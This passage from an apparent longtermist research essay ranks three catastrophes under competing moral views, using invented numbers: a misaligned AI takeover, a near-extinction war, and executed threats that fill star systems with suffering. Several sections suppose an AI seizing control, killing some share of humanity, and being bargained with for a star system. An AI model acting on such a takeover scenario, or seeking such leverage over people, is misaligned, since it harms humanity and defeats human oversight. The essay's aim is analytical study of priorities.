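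Knutsson (2016), in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, replies that traditional utilitarianism faces an equally serious version of the problem. It would require killing everyone if that made room for a sufficiently happier population, such as digital minds that use the same resources more efficiently. Knutsson also disputes Ord's statement that no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism, naming several who have defended it or a similar view. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, even Johan Gustafsson, who wrote *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, accepts that many common objections to the view have counterparts for classical utilitarianism. This reply works as a comparison between the two theories, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects both because they would permit the killing.

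Mogensen instead argues that a view about which outcomes are better doesn't by itself settle what anyone may do. Someone can think an empty universe would contain less that is bad and still believe that killing is wrong and that humanity is worth preserving for other reasons. Popper's position was similar. Ord reports that Popper meant his principle as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, not as the sole test of right action.

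Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering also has practical reasons to reject violence. An attack on civilisation would be much more likely to damage it than to end it, and a damaged civilisation may recover with crueller values, as in the example of war. Violence would also turn almost everyone against the people best placed to argue for preventing suffering. An AI developer or government that associated concern for suffering with sabotage would have strong reasons to exclude those people from decisions about how AI systems bargain.

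Cooperation has more to offer people with suffering-focused views. If 99% of beings in a future would live very well and 1% would suffer terribly, people with almost any moral view would support helping the 1% while leaving everyone else's lives intact, but very few would support preventing everyone from existing. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, a 2023 collection from the Center for Reducing Suffering, contains both defences of suffering-focused views and a chapter called "Why altruists should be cooperative". *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes preventing vast disasters with many very badly off victims as a goal that people can share whether they judge actions by consequences, duties or virtues. Surrogate goals, for example, would prevent most of the suffering from executed threats without requiring anyone to give up a flourishing future, so a person with m at 1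 and a person with m at 1,000 can both support work on them.

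## How do bounded, present-focused and uncertain moral views rank the three losses?

A misaligned takeover ranks first on the symmetric view mainly because people lose billions of galaxies, and each galaxy counts as much as the last. On views that need only modest resources, or that count only people now alive, the worst failure may be a war that kills almost everyone. Executed threats can matter very little or more than anything else, depending on how one adds up goods and bads. Someone unsure between these views must also choose how to compare them, and that choice alone can put any of the three failures first.

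### When value has a ceiling

On a bounded view, total value cannot exceed some limit, however many resources people use. To show the appeal of such a limit, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a free and wonderfully happy society within the solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble is vastly better, a conclusion many people find fanatical.

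Whether a ceiling on value changes the ranking depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a huge number of alien civilisations. Humanity can then add only a tiny amount to the total, and the value curve is almost straight over such a small range. Each extra galaxy adds about as much value as the last, so the linear ranking still holds.

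The ranking changes only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. For example, these views can favour one option even when the alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of total goodness and more likely to reach some.

### Counting goods and bads together or apart

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) describes two ways for a bounded view to combine goods and bads. Let G be the total good in a future, S the total bad, and f a function that levels off as its input grows. Joint aggregation subtracts S from G and then applies f, which gives f(G − S). Separate aggregation applies a function to each total and then subtracts, which gives f(G) − f(S) if both functions have the same limit.

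As an invented example, let f(x) = x / (1 + x), where x is the number of star systems put to their best use. One star system is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and 10²² are worth almost exactly 1. For a negative total, f(−x) = −f(x), so value can't fall below −1. Suppose the baseline contains 5% of the good that all 10²² reachable stars could produce, and nothing bad. The table gives the value of the future, rounded. In the last column, harm has no floor, and each star system of harm subtracts 0.5.

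| What happens | Joint | Separate, floor at −1 | Separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| War destroys half of all resources | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Takeover leaves nothing good or bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed threats use one star system, r = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Executed threats use 1% of resources, r = 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Executed threats use 1% of resources, r = 10 | −1 | 0 | −5 × 10²⁰ |

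With joint aggregation, threats that use 1% of resources destroy almost none of the future's value when r is 1, because the remaining surplus of good is worth hundreds of billions of billions of star systems. When r is 10, the bads outweigh the goods and the future's value falls to its lower bound, a loss twice as large as that from a takeover. The change happens at an r of about 5, where the linear view's value also crosses zero. Forethought likewise expects a mostly great future on a joint view only if bads don't weigh heavily against goods.

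With separate aggregation, extra good cannot make up for harm, because the goods are already at their ceiling. Harm in a single star system, which is one part in 10²² of all resources, is enough to lose half the future's value. If the goods reach their ceiling of 1 and the harms reach a floor of −1, the future is worth 0, so executed threats are as bad as a takeover. If the floor is −10 instead, the future is worth −9 and the loss is ten times as large. With no floor, Forethought expects the future to be worse than nothing.

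These results depend on the baseline containing nothing bad. If ordinary accidents and cruelty would have filled a thousand star systems with suffering anyway, the baseline on the separate view with a floor at −1 is already close to 0. Takeover, war and executed threats would then each lose almost no value. On that view, a future's value depends on whether people can eliminate nearly all suffering, which they would manage in very few futures.

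Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation without a meaningful floor the least implausible kind of bounded view. They object to joint aggregation because it lets a tiny change make a huge difference to a future's value. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy star system turns a future as good as extinction into a mostly great one. With a floor, more suffering hardly matters once a future full of suffering is close to it, so on a separate view with a floor, adding a vast amount of suffering could be worth a small gain in happiness.

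Without a floor, bounded views tend to favour extinction. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, about a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels out near certainty of the best. A commenter on MacAskill and finm's essay suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. On this view, if 1% of individuals suffered as badly as everyone else flourished, the future would lose only 2% of its value. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and agreed that it avoids the tipping problem, but he thought it would probably still make early extinction look very good.

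### Views that one star system could satisfy

Some bounded views are easily satisfied, meaning that modest resources achieve most of the possible value. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, the common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Suppose the baseline is worth 0.9 on an easily satisfied view. If an AI takes over but leaves people one star system, where they build that utopia, the loss is 0.1. If a war kills everyone and leaves no worthwhile successor, the loss is 0.9. On a linear view, both outcomes lose nearly all of the baseline's value.

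But most wars would not kill everyone, and some takeovers would. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would cause extinction in 25% of cases. If he is right, and people keep a comfortable star system in the rest, the average loss from takeover is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. A war whose survivors go on to settle space loses almost nothing on this view, so war is worse than takeover on average only if its chance of causing extinction is more than one in three.

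The star system also has to be a good place to live. In the common-sense utopia, people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. If an AI kept humans as we keep giant pandas, they might be comfortable and safe but lack that freedom, and a view that highly values autonomy could rate their future well below 0.8.

Accommodating easily satisfied views takes few resources, so Forethought recommends giving them a small share. The same reasoning applies to bargaining with a misaligned AI. A guaranteed star system would preserve eight-ninths of the baseline on the easily satisfied view, and the AI would give up one part in 10²² of the reachable stars.

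People may have to give up less to reach deals with each other if they do so early. Forethought notes that many people might now get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are extremely rich, they may want more resources for purposes that have no such limit.

### Views that count people now alive

Person-affecting views count one outcome as worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. An empty galaxy is no loss on these views, because the people who might have lived there never exist and so are not made worse off. *Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay on population ethics, discusses the closely related "intuition of neutrality", which denies that creating happy lives has positive value. It argues that every view in this area has drawbacks, so pointing one out is not enough to refute a view.

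If only people now alive count, the ranking depends on their deaths and suffering over their lifetimes, not on the share of the cosmos that each failure destroys. A takeover that killed half of them, as Greenblatt guesses one would on average, would cause about 4 billion deaths. That would be worse than a war that killed 1 billion and less bad than one that killed 6 billion, whether the survivors' descendants settled every reachable galaxy or a tyrant ruled those galaxies forever.

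Delay matters much more on these views than on linear ones, which would treat a century's delay as trivial. Suppose that each of 8 billion people would have lived another 60 years in peace, and that 20 of those years depend on medicine AI would soon have invented. A takeover that kills half of them and treats the rest well destroys 240 billion years of life. If a war instead kills a quarter and sets medicine back by a century, 120 billion years are lost through deaths and another 120 billion because the survivors don't get the new medicine. The two are equally bad on these invented figures.

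On a present-focused view, executed threats don't matter if they happen after everyone now alive has died. They could still rank first if a threatener took living people hostage, or if medicine kept people now alive from dying before the threats were executed.

Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives also think it is bad to create miserable ones. Their view counts future suffering in full but doesn't treat the absence of future happy lives as a loss. Carrying out a threat to fill 1% of the reachable galaxies with suffering minds would then be far worse than the death of everyone on Earth, and the three losses would rank much as they do on a strict suffering-focused view.

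### Three views to average

Suppose someone has a 35% credence in a linear symmetric view, 20% in a linear view that gives suffering a moral weight of 100, and 45% in a view that counts only people now alive. These credences are invented. The baseline future has a value of 0.05 and contains almost no suffering. The takeover reduces the future's value to 0 and kills half of the people now alive. The war kills three-quarters of them, but the survivors settle space after a century's delay. The executed threats use 1% of all resources, long after everyone now alive has died.

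| View | Credence | Loss from takeover | Loss from war | Loss from executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and symmetric | 35% | 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0105 |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | 0.05 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.0005 |
| People now alive | 45% | 4 billion deaths | 6 billion deaths | 0 |

The simplest approach, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely, which here ranks war first. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that the answer depends on how finely one divides theories. If the person distinguishes two versions of the view that counts people now alive, differing only in how they compare deaths at different ages, each might get a credence of 22.5%. The linear view then becomes the most likely and takeover ranks first, although nothing important has changed.

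The approach also ignores how much is at stake. In one example, Susan is unsure whether chimpanzee welfare matters and must choose between three medical treatments. Two are each right on one theory and extremely wrong on the other. The third, which is slightly wrong on both, seems the sensible choice.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising "expected choiceworthiness", where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its choiceworthiness on each moral theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory. This treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. Applying it to the three failures means averaging each loss across the moral views in the same way, which requires putting the views on a common scale.

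### The problem of a common scale

Putting deaths and shares of the cosmos on one scale can make some views irrelevant. Suppose all three views agree on the value of saving one life today, and the best feasible future is worth 10²⁸ such lives on the linear view. A takeover then loses the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶ lives on the linear view, and 4 × 10⁹ on the view that counts only people now alive. The view that counts only people now alive has practically no influence on the result, even though it has the highest credence of the three. Someone otherwise certain of it would still rank takeover as a worse loss than war if their credence in the linear view was as low as four in a billion billion.

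MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of problem "fanaticism". In their example, Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Under simple averaging, he should not lie. Averaging can also give no answer at all, because he should have some credence in theories on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong too. They reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, as with a small chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution in either case.

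Even without infinite stakes, two moral views can be put on a common scale in more than one way. A moral weight of 100 on suffering could mean that happiness counts as much as on the symmetric view and suffering counts 100 times as much, or that suffering counts the same and happiness counts a hundredth as much. Both readings fit the suffering-focused view equally well because they give the same ratio of suffering to happiness. But executed threats have the largest average loss if the two views agree about happiness, while takeover does if they agree about suffering.

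A third possibility is to make the largest loss the same size on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a theory's weight would then depend on the size of the universe, because it is tied to the best or worst outcome the theory allows. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who set the best feasible future to 1 on every theory would have had to cut the weight of unbounded theories in everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill calls this method "a big mistake" that seems natural only because of the notation. Averaging scores on a value scale from 0 to 1 has the same flaw.

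### An equal say for each theory

When moral theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose making their variance equal. Variance measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each theory's losses by its standard deviation stops any theory from dominating just because its numbers are large. They argue that two theories with the same credence then have the same influence across decisions in general.

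The next table shows the average losses under each method. The units differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The variance rows use four outcomes: the three failures and a future without any of them. The last row assigns a probability of 10% each to takeover and war, 1% to executed threats, and 79% to no failure.

| What is equal across the views | Takeover | War | Executed threats | Largest loss |
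|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life today and of a unit of happiness | 0.0275 | About 0 | 0.204 | Executed threats |
| Value of a life today and of a unit of suffering | 0.0176 | About 0 | 0.0057 | Takeover |
| Size of the largest loss | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.27 | Takeover |
| Variance, with equal weight on each outcome | 1.57 | 1.04 | 0.65 | Takeover |
| Variance, with outcomes weighted by probability | 2.14 | 1.32 | 2.24 | Executed threats |

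The two variance rows differ because rare outcomes add little to the standard deviation. When executed threats have a weight of 1% instead of 25%, the standard deviation on the suffering-focused view falls from about 0.43 to 0.10. Dividing by the smaller number makes the loss from threats look more than four times as large. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the method needs a way to decide how much weight each possibility gets. Without one, counting a single option as two would change the answer.

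In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson raises a further objection to both following one's favourite theory and equalising variance. Over a series of decisions, either method can recommend choices that are worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any credence in. He argues that other methods that avoid comparing value between theories have the same problem.

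Moorhouse and MacAskill found a similar disagreement between methods of comparing moral views when they evaluated two strategies. The cautious strategy has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They gave equal credence to one unbounded and two bounded views. The cautious strategy was strongly favoured when they set extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view, and narrowly favoured when they equalised the views' variance. When they compared the views in pairs, using outcomes on which each pair seemed to agree, the ambitious strategy looked far better.

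### Bargaining between views

Another approach is to imagine a delegate for each view, with bargaining power equal to the credence in that view. Suppose the three delegates divide a budget between preventing takeovers, wars and executed threats, and each pound lowers the probability of the failure it is spent on by the same amount. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of negotiation, the delegates choose the split that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that delegate's view. The views don't need a common scale, because changing one view's units multiplies every possible product by the same number and so doesn't change which split is chosen.

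If nobody spends anything without a deal, the best split gives about 82% of the budget to preventing takeovers, 18% to preventing executed threats and nothing to preventing wars. Preventing takeovers is a good compromise because it is the linear delegate's first choice and saves two-thirds as many people now alive as preventing wars would.

The result changes if, without a deal, each delegate would spend a share of the budget equal to their credence. That would put 35% towards preventing takeovers, 20% towards preventing executed threats and 45% towards preventing wars. No other split is better for all three delegates, so they keep this one, and preventing wars gets the most money. Forethought points out more generally that the outcome of any bargaining process depends on who has power and what happens if nobody agrees.

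In draft work, MacAskill finds that under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get somewhat more weight than goods such as happiness. He personally estimates around 4 to 10 times as much. That range includes about 5, the weight at which executed threats become as bad as a takeover when the baseline is 0.05 and t is 1%.
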